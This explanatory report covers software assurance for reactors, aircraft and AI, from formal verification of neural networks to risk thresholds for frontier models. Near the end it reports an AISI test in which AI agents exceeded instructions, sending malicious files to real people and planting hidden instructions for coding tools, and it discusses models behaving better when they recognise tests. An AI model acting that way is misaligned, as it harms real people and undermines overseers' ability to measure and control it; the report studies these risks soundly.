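Canada's regulator relied more heavily on mathematical inspection. Each of the four reactors at Ontario Hydro's Darlington station has two computer-controlled shutdown systems, one that drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core and one that injects a neutron-absorbing liquid. In the late 1980s the Atomic Energy Control Board could not confirm through ordinary reviews that the software was correct, so it consulted David Parnas, a computer scientist who had long argued for precise software documentation.

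His method used tables that list every possible combination of conditions and the required output for each. One team wrote tables from the requirements and another wrote them from the code. A third team worked through both sets to show that they agreed, and a fourth audited the work. The third team's comparison was the same kind as checking the valve function against its contract, but done by hand. Ontario Hydro also tested the software with randomly generated accident scenarios.

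The inspection delayed the first reactor's licence, which the board granted in 1990. The board judged the software safe enough to use but too hard to modify safely, and told Ontario Hydro to rewrite it. The company and its partners developed a stricter standard for the new version and automated some of the checking with a theorem prover.

Darlington shows that a regulator can demand something close to a proof of code for a real reactor, and how laborious this becomes when developers did not plan for it. The shutdown programs were far smaller than the one at Sizewell B, yet checking them took years of specialist work.

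### American rules on shared software failures

The NRC has relied mainly on diversity to guard against software mistakes. Under a policy it adopted in 1993, an applicant with a digital protection system has to assume that a software mistake disables every channel running the same program, and analyse each accident in the plant's safety analysis on that assumption. If the failure could stop the plant from performing a necessary safety function, the applicant has to provide another way to perform it that the same mistake is unlikely to affect.

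The backup does not need to meet the strictest quality standards for safety equipment if it is good enough to do its job. Operators also need separate displays and manual controls for the most important safety functions. The analysis can use realistic assumptions instead of the pessimistic ones normally required for accidents, because the NRC considers a software failure of this kind unlikely.

A conventional relay circuit could serve as the backup, and no one would have to estimate how often the software fails. But the plant would have more equipment to maintain, and the backup may shut the reactor down unnecessarily. Developers of simple, well-tested software have also complained that the rule gives them little credit for the software's quality.

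In 2023 the NRC allowed applicants to use risk assessment to justify other ways of dealing with these failures. Such an alternative is easiest to justify when the overall risk stays low even if the analyst assumes the software always fails. Otherwise, the applicant needs a credible probability of software failure, which the original rule did not require.

### Part 53

Core damage is a poor measure for some new reactor designs. In certain molten-salt reactors, for example, the fuel is already liquid in normal operation, so a melted core is not a sign of an accident. In 2019 Congress told the NRC to write a framework that would work for different reactor technologies. The agency finished the resulting rule, known as Part 53, well before the end-2027 deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026). The rule took effect on 29 April 2026.

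Part 53 is optional, and applicants can still use the two older licensing routes, Parts 50 and 52, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026). Under those routes, PRA mostly complements prescriptive requirements. *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes PRA as central under Part 53, where it helps determine which equipment counts as important to safety and how the plant plans for emergencies and security threats. The PRA should cover external hazards, unusual fuels and coolants, and accidents that affect several reactor modules at once.

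Applicants also propose their own risk measures and limits. This suits reactors for which core damage has no clear meaning, but the NRC will have to judge whether each measure captures the harms that matter and whether each limit is strict enough. It has much less operating experience to inform those judgments than it has for conventional reactors.

Some of that experience may come from government demonstration reactors. In October 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets applicants use data from these reactors under Parts 50 and 53. Applicants must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety, according to ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data*. Boeing's battery estimate went wrong partly because nobody had documented such a comparison between industrial and aircraft cells.

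## What formal proof can certify about learned systems

The engineers at Airbus, Thales and Matra proved programs that followed a written design. A neural network has no such design. It is a long calculation with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a computer tunes until the outputs fit a large set of examples. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) contrasts functions inferred from data in this way with functions coded from requirements. DO-178C expects requirements to be traceable to lines of code, but a reviewer cannot trace a requirement to particular parameters.

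Proof can still be useful, depending on what engineers try to prove. Suppose a plant replaces the valve program with a network that reads the pressure and temperature and decides when to close the valve. Engineers could try to prove that a small sensor error never changes the network's decision, which tools can already do for small networks. It is easier to prove that ordinary software around the network closes the valve above 70 bar, whatever the network decides. Proving that the pipe will not burst is the hardest, because it depends on a model of the whole plant.

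### Bounding a small network

A network with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the method. Here x1 and x2 are scaled readings, and the network closes the valve if y is above zero:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
h2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
y  = h1 − 2 × h2
```

For readings of 1 and 0.5, h1 is 1.5, h2 is 0.5 and y is 0.5, so the valve closes. An engineer wants to know whether it would still close if each reading were wrong by up to 0.1. Researchers call this property local robustness. The simplest check carries a range of values through each step:

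```
x1 is between 0.9 and 1.1      x2 is between 0.4 and 0.6
h1 is between 1.3 and 1.7      h2 is between 0.3 and 0.7
y is at least 1.3 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.1
```

The result is inconclusive, because y might fall below zero. But the calculation is too pessimistic. It combines the lowest h1, which needs x1 to be 0.9, with the highest h2, which needs x1 to be 1.1. A better tool keeps track of the formulas. Both sums stay positive over the whole range, so the "max" has no effect and the network simplifies:

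```
y = (x1 + x2) − 2 × (x1 − x2) = 3 × x2 − x1
y is at least 3 × 0.4 − 1.1 = 0.1
```

This proves that the valve closes for every combination of errors up to 0.1. With errors of up to 0.15, y can fall to −0.1, and the tool can report the readings (1.15 and 0.35) that keep the valve open.

Larger networks are harder to verify because many hidden units can be either zero or positive within the permitted range. The tool may have to consider both cases for each unit, so 300 undecided units could produce 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The best tools first calculate bounds that need little computation, then split into cases only where those bounds do not settle the answer.

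### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition called VNN-COMP, which is growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part that year, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools for 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

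That 94% does not apply to networks in general. The people who propose problems often simplify the networks so that the tools can handle them, and some remove the easiest cases. The largest network, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, has been included in the tests since 2022 but accounts for only 18 problems, some of which involve changing a single pixel.

Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to verify. The two in the competition's image-classification test have 68,000 and 76,000 parameters, after the proposers cut the number of layers to make verification feasible. Both networks classify only about 60% of ordinary images correctly. A language model with a billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is over 13,000 times larger.

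Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but its accuracy suffers. The competition includes classifiers that Kaulen trained with some of the best available methods for this purpose. For three of them, Ladner and colleagues report these results:

| Image set | Permitted change in each colour value | Images classified correctly | Classified correctly, with proof of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
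| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% |

A change of 2/255 is barely visible, yet the tool could not prove the answer correct for a third of the CIFAR-10 images. Some of those images have counterexamples, and on others the tool ran out of time after 1,000 seconds. A system with proofs for two-thirds of its inputs could still be useless in an aircraft.

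Certifiers would also have to ask whether the tools are sound. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, while α,β-CROWN gave one. The organisers usually do not know the right answer in advance, so they discover a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a counterexample. They eventually want every tool to write out its proofs for a separate program to check, the approach Wagner and colleagues explored for aircraft software.

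Rounding is a further problem because many tools reason about exact numbers, while a computer rounds at each step. A network that barely satisfies a property in theory may therefore violate it on a real processor. The competition's organisers fixed the software and hardware used to check counterexamples so that borderline cases would at least give repeatable results. An aircraft manufacturer would also have to meet DO-333's condition on compiled code.

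### Finding something worth proving

Proof works best where engineers can state what the network should do. ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, is the standard example. It has 45 networks, each with 300 hidden units and five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. Researchers wrote ten properties for it. One limits the score the network may give to "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower.

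Nobody can write a similar rule for recognising pedestrians, because no formula defines which combinations of pixels show a person. Engineers instead take labelled photographs and prove that small changes to them do not alter the system's answer. Such a proof covers far more images than testing could, but all of them closely resemble the original photographs, so it may not cover an image of a pedestrian carrying a large mirror.

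Language adds another difficulty, as one of the competition's benchmarks shows. Its designers wanted to verify that a chatbot recognises when someone asks whether it is human. A language model converts each sentence into a point with 30 coordinates, and a small network with about 4,000 parameters classifies the point. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways and drew the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The tools try to prove that the network classifies every point in the box correctly.

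A successful proof covers infinitely many points, but the next user's wording may map to a point outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the points. It therefore establishes an exact property of the small classifier, but provides much weaker evidence about whether the chatbot will recognise the question.

### What aviation authorities might accept

In their joint project ForMuLA, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace looked for places where proofs about networks could earn certification credit. The project's report, published in April 2023, concentrated on the stability of the learning algorithm and of the trained model, meaning that small changes in the training data or the inputs should not cause large changes in the output.

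Their example was a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical component will last. Collins also supplied networks of this kind, with 60,000 to 262,000 parameters, to VNN-COMP. One set of properties limits how much the estimate can change when 2 to 16 sensor inputs change by 5% to 40%. Another requires the estimate to move in the right direction when the readings change, and a third requires it to stay within a specified range for certain inputs. These properties are closer to real engineering requirements than a rule that invisible changes to a photograph must not alter a network's output.

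EASA has described the project's formal methods as an efficient means of meeting certification objectives. But an applicant has to show more than stability. A network trained only on summer flights could be stable and still give wrong outputs throughout the winter. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence*, on a later research project, lists two further topics: whether the data represent the conditions of use, and whether performance carries over to new data.

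Developers usually use statistical methods to put an upper limit on a learned system's error on new data, with a stated confidence level. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Clavière presents a way to prove such a limit mathematically. Someone still has to justify the description of the conditions that the limit covers.

The broader rules mostly extend development assurance to data and training, an approach EASA calls learning assurance. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the specifications cover AI that assists people and AI that works in a team with them, and a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA also took comments until 12 August 2026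 on the third issue of its AI concept paper, a guidance document.

The main industry standard still appears unfinished, judging by its publishers' schedules. SAE International, an American standards body, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee in 2019. Warwick's *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* reports that the committee found existing standards inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the committee's new standard, numbered both ARP6983 and ED-324, in June 2026, while a EUROCAE list gave a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls the draft a process standard, so it would mainly give credit for how developers work.

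The FAA has sponsored a more flexible approach, which Paul, Prince and colleagues apply to a system that helps line up an aircraft with a runway. The applicant has to argue that the developers defined the right behaviour, that the system has that behaviour, and that nothing else in it causes unacceptable harm. A proof could help show that the system behaves as defined, but it would do little to show that the developers defined the right behaviour.

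For industrial equipment, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published technical report TR 5469 in 2024. It divides AI components into those that existing functional-safety standards can cover, those that need additional methods, and those for which no adequate methods exist. The report offers only guidance; a follow-up specification, TS 22440, would add requirements but was still a draft in 2025. In both aviation and industry, then, proofs and statistics are ways to meet particular objectives within a process, much as they are for conventional software.

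### Proving the software around the network

The valve does not need a proved network if a proved program can overrule it. The old valve program already remembers whether the pressure has exceeded 70 bar, and only its second line has to change:

```
hold(k) = network_hold(k) and not tripped(k)
```

If the program has tripped, "not tripped" is false, so the valve closes whatever the network outputs. The proof does not use the network's parameters, so it would remain valid if the operator replaced the network with one a thousand times larger. Engineers could meet DO-333's conditions for these few lines in the usual way.

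Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of external guard for systems that use AI. Their *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) distinguishes "safe use of AI" from "safe AI" and argues that developers should concentrate on safe use. They would treat the learned component as an untrusted black box. Most of the assurance can then come from the guard, and weaker evidence about the network may be enough.

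The arrangement depends on a guard that can detect danger. A pressure sensor is simple, but a guard for a self-driving car has to detect a child in the road, and Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it may need machine learning. Engineers can use a different kind of network or sensor for the guard, but they then have to show that the guard and the system it monitors rarely fail together, which is the same difficulty they faced with multiple versions of one program.

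A program can check whether an AI agent is trying to delete a protected file, but it cannot easily check whether a legal memo is misleading. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that correctness is hard to specify for office work of this kind, even when mistakes have serious consequences.

### Guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers want proofs to also cover the effects of an AI system's actions in the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes doing this with three components: a mathematical model of the world, a safety specification that says which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that shows whether the AI system's behaviour meets the specification in that model.

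For the gas plant, an AI system might propose a schedule for opening and closing hundreds of valves. The world model would describe the pipes, the gas, the weather and equipment failures. The specification might allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of a burst pipe. If the verifier could establish that the schedule met that limit, a "gatekeeper" would let the schedule run, and otherwise would block it. Nobody would have to understand how the AI system came up with the schedule.

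The proposal grades each component on its own scale and, despite its name, does not require certainty. World models range from none, through learned simulators that people cannot inspect, to models audited by experts and models proved consistent with physical laws. Specifications range from none to a complete account of what people want. Verification ranges from no numerical guarantee, through testing and probability estimates, to full proof. Much of the middle of the verification scale is probabilistic, so a "guaranteed safe" system might come with something closer to a nuclear risk assessment than to a theorem about code.

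A small benchmark in VNN-COMP shows what such a guarantee covers. Tools must prove that a neural controller keeps a small drone stable, but the drone in the proof is itself a neural network trained to imitate how a drone moves in two dimensions. A sound proof about this network may therefore not apply to a real drone in a crosswind.

Doubt about the model can easily outweigh the proved limit. Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important. If they pessimistically assume that harm follows whenever it does, the limit becomes:

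```
10⁻⁶ + 0.01 = about 1%
```

Making the proof ten times stronger would not noticeably change this result.

### The dispute over world models

Andrew Dickson argues against the proposal in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He says that mathematical proofs apply to symbols, while the most serious threats from AI involve physical and social systems that nobody can model well enough for such proofs. To prove that a new molecule is harmless, for example, a verifier would need an extremely detailed model of human biology and accurate data about the current state of the world. Someone would also have to inspect the physical equipment to confirm that it was the system described in the proof.

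Supporters can answer part of this by using cautious models, which overestimate danger without reproducing every detail. For example, a laboratory could forbid any molecule outside an approved list, so the verifier would need no model of the human body. The same approach made Joyce's power-supply model acceptable under DO-333. However, a cautious model also blocks many harmless and useful actions.

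Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme on the idea, offers further answers. Where nobody can justify a single probability, the model can represent that uncertainty explicitly. While the system runs, a monitor can compare its observations with the model and raise an alarm when they disagree. The specification can also limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, so that the system is not blamed for dangers that already exist.

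These answers work well for an electricity grid, because engineers have tested models of it, can state limits on voltage and frequency, and often have time to switch to a backup controller after an alarm. They work less well when the first unexpected event is itself the disaster, as it was at Fukushima, and even less well for a general-purpose assistant. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that the assistant's developer does not know where people will use it, so the developers of each application would have to describe the environment and analyse the hazards.

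Bloomfield and Rushby also found only three of their eight engineering steps in the proposal, though they allow that the others might be implicit. Ammann's plan proposes research on some of the missing material, such as helping people find hidden assumptions in a specification and deciding whose preferences it should reflect. It does not yet give certifiers a method for showing that the list of harms is complete.

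### Cheaper proofs of ordinary software

AI may help formal proof more than formal proof helps AI. In 2009, researchers finished verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, which has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof took roughly 11 person-years, and the methods and tools took about nine more. Even without the tools, that is fewer than four lines of code per person per working day. Few companies could afford that much work, although Ammann notes that verified components such as seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a manned helicopter.

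Language models can now write many such proofs. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc et al., 2025) presents 12,504 formal specifications and tests whether models can write both a program and a proof that it meets its specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, a language whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically. They succeeded on 44% in Verus, a tool for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean, where whoever writes the proof has to supply more of the argument. On the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct, the success rate had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

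Those results are from September 2025, and models have improved considerably since. But most of the problems are short, so a high success rate on them does not establish the cost of proving a product correct. Certification would add costs for tool qualification, compiled code and review.

A small, conventional program can check a proof written by an AI, so nobody has to trust the AI. A proof also leaves less room for cheating than a set of tests, which an AI system can pass by handling only the tested cases. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) makes this point. It is an interview with Dalrymple from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the British government body that funds the Safeguarded AI programme.

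The checker is essential, and not every AI-written tool comes with one. Vibecheck, the runner-up at VNN-COMP 2026, is a verifier that its developers produced in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. It had no recorded errors in the main track, which is impressive for software developed so quickly. But a certifier would still need evidence that its claims of proof are sound, because competition results are only a form of testing.

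People also have to write the specification that a program is proved to meet. Suppose an AI system has to write a program that controls a valve and prove that the hold-open signal is off whenever the pressure exceeds 70 bar. A program that never sends the signal meets this requirement, but the plant then receives no gas. Engineers can add a requirement that the valve stays open at normal pressure. The AI system may then produce a sensible program with a valid proof, but people still have to choose the right pressure limit.

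As proofs take less work, the specification therefore becomes a larger share of the total effort. A hypothetical project might spend ten person-years on proofs and one on writing and reviewing the specification. If AI cuts the proof work by 95%, the total falls from 11 person-years to 1.5, and the specification accounts for two-thirds of it. Ammann likewise expects trust to concentrate in "the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit carefully.

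Reviewers may also have much more to audit. Ammann cites a test in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line software toolkit on its own, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. If each AI-written program needs its own specification, reviewers could become the bottleneck even if proofs took no effort to produce. Reusable specifications for common components, such as encryption libraries, would help most.

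### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. It was supposed to demonstrate gatekeepers in safety-critical industries and build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind them. ARIA had reserved £18 million for an organisation that would develop the specialised AI needed for this.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that part shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained that general AI models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. He had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected. Ammann, who now directs the programme, says another reason was that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The £18 million went to tools for modelling and proof instead.

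The new plan starts with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. This is a sensible start because software has an exact meaning and engineers can state many security properties precisely. Verifying a firewall is also much closer to verifying seL4 than to proving something about an AI system's effects on the world. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy, transport and medical devices, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

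ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* puts the total budget at £59 million and invites teams to build security-critical software with AI-written, machine-checked proofs. The current round opened on 4 September 2026, with a cut-off of 31 October. Teams will work in eight-week cycles and must state the threats and assumptions behind each proof. A separate group will then attack the finished software, which may expose a false assumption that the proof checker could not detect.

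## What probability targets would require of frontier AI

To regulate frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) the way the FAA regulates catastrophic failures, someone would have to estimate how often a model will cause serious harm and compare that frequency with a limit. Proofs about ordinary software do not provide such estimates. Researchers have started to make them, and for one common kind of cybercrime, the high end of the published range is about 200 times the low end.

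### What made the numbers usable

Aviation and nuclear regulators could use probability targets because they had clearly defined harmful events, failure records for components, designs that changed slowly, and ways to check whether failures were independent.

Investigators can agree on whether an aircraft has crashed or a reactor core has melted. It is harder to decide what to count for a general AI model, which may contribute to a fraud, a wrong diagnosis or a cyberattack and is usually one cause among several. A regulator could define a few severe events precisely, but a limit on those events would not cover other harms.

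Data on component failures are mostly missing for frontier AI. Engineers can count the failures of thousands of similar pumps, but a neural network's parameters do not fail one at a time, so testers cannot build a fault tree from them and have to measure the whole model instead.

AI has one advantage over aircraft in that it is used far more. Suppose a model answers a billion requests a day. By the zero-failure formula, five days without a failure would show with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion requests, whereas the world's jets would need 57 years to fly the equivalent number of hours. This method could work for a harm that is visible in the answer itself, such as a leaked credit-card number, but not for one that appears months later in a laboratory. In either case, the evidence would arrive only after release.

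The count would also have to restart whenever the developer changed the model, and developers often replace models within months. Even an unchanged model may behave differently when a customer connects it to new tools.

Independence is the weakest point. All copies of a model share its faults, so running a thousand of them provides no more protection than running one. A second model that checks the first may also share many of its faults if both learned from similar data.

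### Accidents and attacks

A failure rate makes most sense for accidents. If a model gives dangerous medical advice in one out of a million conversations this month, and next month's conversations are similar, its developer can expect roughly the same rate next month.

Attackers choose their requests, so this kind of rate does not describe misuse. Security evaluators instead score how much effort an attack requires. Nuclear regulation also treats attacks separately. The NRC's 1986 safety goals leave out sabotage, and American operators must instead defend their plants against an attacking force with specified abilities.

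Analysts can still estimate the yearly harm from misuse if the crime is common. Criminals launch ransomware attacks every day, so police and security companies have some idea of how many groups carry them out and what their victims lose. No comparable records exist for biological attacks that use AI.

Harm caused by an AI agent that exceeds its instructions has features of both an accident and an attack. Nobody intends the harm, so for the developer it is an accident. But the agent can try one route after another towards its goal until it finds a gap in the safeguards, much as an attacker would.

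### Proposals for a numerical limit

A regulator could limit the computing power used to train a model, the model's capabilities, or the harm it is likely to cause. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare these options in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Computing power is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk. Capabilities are a better guide, although harm also depends on who uses the model and how well society has prepared. A risk threshold addresses the harm directly, and might, for example, limit how much an AI system may increase the likelihood that cybercriminals cause a given amount of damage.

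Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. Regulators can express different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so avoid being strict about one and lax about another. A company that has fixed its limit in advance cannot easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. The company also remains free to find better safety measures.

Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different assessors about different steps towards a harm, so that no single assessor controls the total. This would help against deliberate manipulation, but Boeing's battery estimate was hundreds of times too low with no sign that anyone had rigged it.

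They therefore recommend an indirect approach. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would raise the risk above that level. It would make most of its decisions by testing for those capabilities, with risk estimates as one input.

Someone still has to choose the number, and the limits used in other industries vary widely. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year, depending on the industry and country. Regulators also have to decide whether to limit each danger separately or all of them together. American regulators once limited each of three dangers from rocket launches to about 30 in a million, then replaced these with a combined limit of 100 in a million. An AI regulator who set a limit for each danger would have to consider how many dangers there are.

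Koessler and colleagues would usually limit how much AI adds to the risk of crimes that already exist. But it is unclear whether a company should measure that added risk against a world without AI or one that already contains its competitors' models. If each company assumes that its competitors will release something equally dangerous, each can argue that its own model adds almost no risk.

### A ransomware estimate, step by step

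*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents numerical models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Eight of the researchers, including Murray, work at SaferAI, a French non-profit. In one scenario, a criminal group of about ten people breaks into a company with 75 to 250 employees, steals its data, encrypts its files and demands a ransom.

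They first estimated the yearly losses without AI. They assumed that about 700 groups and individuals use ransomware services, then narrowed these in stages by size, choice of victim and method to about ten groups. They had found little data on failed attacks, and their three rough calculations of the number of attempts gave 150, 350 and 400 per group each year. They chose 200.

An attack has to succeed at nine uncertain steps, from entering the network to encrypting the files. The best estimates for these steps give:

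```
0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80  =  0.064
```

Each figure is the chance of success at that step if the attacker has got that far. A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since only about 30% of victims pay. The yearly total is therefore:

```
10 groups × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million  =  about $102 million
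```

To account for AI, Murray and colleagues used two sets of hacking tests, Cybench (40 puzzles from hacking competitions) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). They asked experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes an earlier trial of this method with one benchmark and one risk factor.

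Nine cybersecurity experts answered for the ransomware scenario. Collecting their answers took so much time that Murray and colleagues also had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds. For the other eight scenarios, they relied on these simulated experts alone. They then drew 100,000 sets of values from the simulated experts' ranges and calculated the losses for each set. These are the results for the ransomware scenario:

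| AI available to attackers | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best as of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve the hardest tasks in both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The first row's most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million total without AI, but this does not show that AI made no difference, because the total is a product of best guesses while the table summarises whole ranges. Models have also improved considerably since October 2025, so attackers today may be closer to the second row.

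These ranges would be of little use to a regulator, because neither row would clearly pass or fail a limit of, say, $150 million a year. Nuclear estimates can also be very uncertain, and the example from Siu and colleagues spans a factor of 100. But the NRC can compare the failure rates of pumps and generators with operating records, whereas most of the ransomware inputs have no such check.

The estimate also depends on which experts are used. The human experts expected AI to increase losses by much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. The two groups mostly agreed on the chances of success at each step but disagreed about quantities such as the number of attackers, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower.

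In two of the nine scenarios, the simulated experts' answers implied that AI in October 2025 had reduced the losses. Their rationale was that unreliable tools might hinder a skilled attacker, which is possible. But part of the reduction was an artifact of the method. A small chance of an enormous loss raises the average, and the simulated experts often gave narrower ranges that excluded such losses, so the average could fall even if the best guess stayed the same.

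Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can get around an AI model's safeguards and that defenders do not improve their defenses, both of which raise the estimates. The researchers do not account for entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers the estimates. They also had to use some tests that poorly match the skills in question. For example, they used Cybench's puzzles to estimate how well AI would help with ransom negotiations.

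They advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and hope that publishing them will show experts where they disagree. Someone who believes there are 40 groups, the top of the range, can change that number and see the total without AI rise to about $410 million.

The same arithmetic shows what happens when a risk limit is turned into a capability threshold. Suppose a regulator lets AI add $50 million a year to these losses by making attacks more successful:

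```
10 groups:  $50 million / (10 × 200 × $0.8 million)  =  3.1 percentage points
40 groups:  $50 million / (40 × 200 × $0.8 million)  =  0.8 percentage points
```

With ten groups, an AI model could raise the chance of entering the network from 60% to about 90% before reaching the limit, but with 40 groups it could raise it only to about 67%. A capability threshold therefore makes the uncertainty in the risk estimate harder to see without removing it.

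### How far to trust the experts

Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the effects of AI, and nine accepted. One gave a value that was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. Experts whose estimates differ most from the group's should generally be less sure of them, but the correlation between distance from the group's estimate and uncertainty averaged only 0.38.

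Evidence also suggests that experts tend to underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional forecasting record, expected it in 2035. AI systems reached that standard in 2025. In 2026 the institute reported that benchmark results still suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

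This doesn't necessarily mean that experts also underestimate harm. Murray and colleagues avoid part of the problem by asking experts what would happen if AI reached a given level, not when it will. But the experts' answers are much harder to check than a prediction about a mathematics competition, because the victim of a cyberattack may never find out whether the attacker used AI.

### Ten runs out of 122

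Tests of AI behaviour require less guesswork. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran AI agents 122 times on hacking challenges. In ten of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, including against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it.

The actions included sending malicious files to real people and planting hidden instructions for AI coding tools, according to Scientific American. In the most serious sequence, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer refused. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

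Agents went beyond their instructions in ten of 122 runs, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent and alike, the true rate would probably be between about 4% and 15%. But AISI tested seven models, and nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5. If AISI had divided the runs equally, Mythos 5 would have had about 17 and gone beyond its instructions in about half of them, while five models would have had no incidents, so the 8.2% would not describe any of the models. The runs may not have been independent either, because some agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

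The conditions were also very different from ordinary use. The task was hacking, and AISI had provided internet access and disabled the classifiers that normally block cyber misuse of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Multiplying 8.2% by the number of people who use these models would therefore be meaningless. The rate is not a probability of harm either, since the attempts failed.

The tests still show that agents can act this way without being told to. Anyone who claims that ordinary use is much safer has to explain which differences make it safer. If the reason is the classifiers, the claim depends on how reliably they work.

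If AISI had seen no incidents in 122 independent runs, it could have said with 95% confidence only that the incident rate was below about 2.5%.

AI models can also recognise tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The best model scored 0.83 at telling them apart and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing would score 0.5 and perfect answers 1.

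Unlike a pump or valve, a model may recognise a test and behave better than it would in use, which would make the measured failure rate too low. An agent could also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of an exercise. AISI was unsure how far its agent understood that its targets were real, according to a passage of the technical report that the programmer Simon Willison quotes.

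### Bounding harm with cautious theories

A different proposal is a guardrail that would estimate the risk of each action just before an AI system takes it. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues develop part of the mathematics for it. As data arrive, the guardrail would update the probabilities of many theories of how the world works. It would cautiously estimate the chance of harm from each proposed action and reject the action if that estimate was too high.

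Suppose there are three theories about what will happen if an AI system opens a particular valve:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm if the theory is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% | 0.0009 |
| B | 9% | 5% | 0.0045 |
| C | 1% | 40% | 0.0040 |

Adding the products gives an average risk of about 0.9%. Bengio and colleagues instead pick the theory with the largest product, a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic, and use its chance of harm as the bound. Here that is theory B, so the bound is 5%. A 1% limit would allow the action if applied to the average, but block it if applied to this more cautious bound.

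The bound is high enough if A or B is true. If C is true, the real risk is eight times the bound. More data should correct this, because the true theory tends to become more probable as observations accumulate. If C's probability rose to 20%, its product would be 0.08. B's product could be no more than 0.04, so the bound would rise to 40%.

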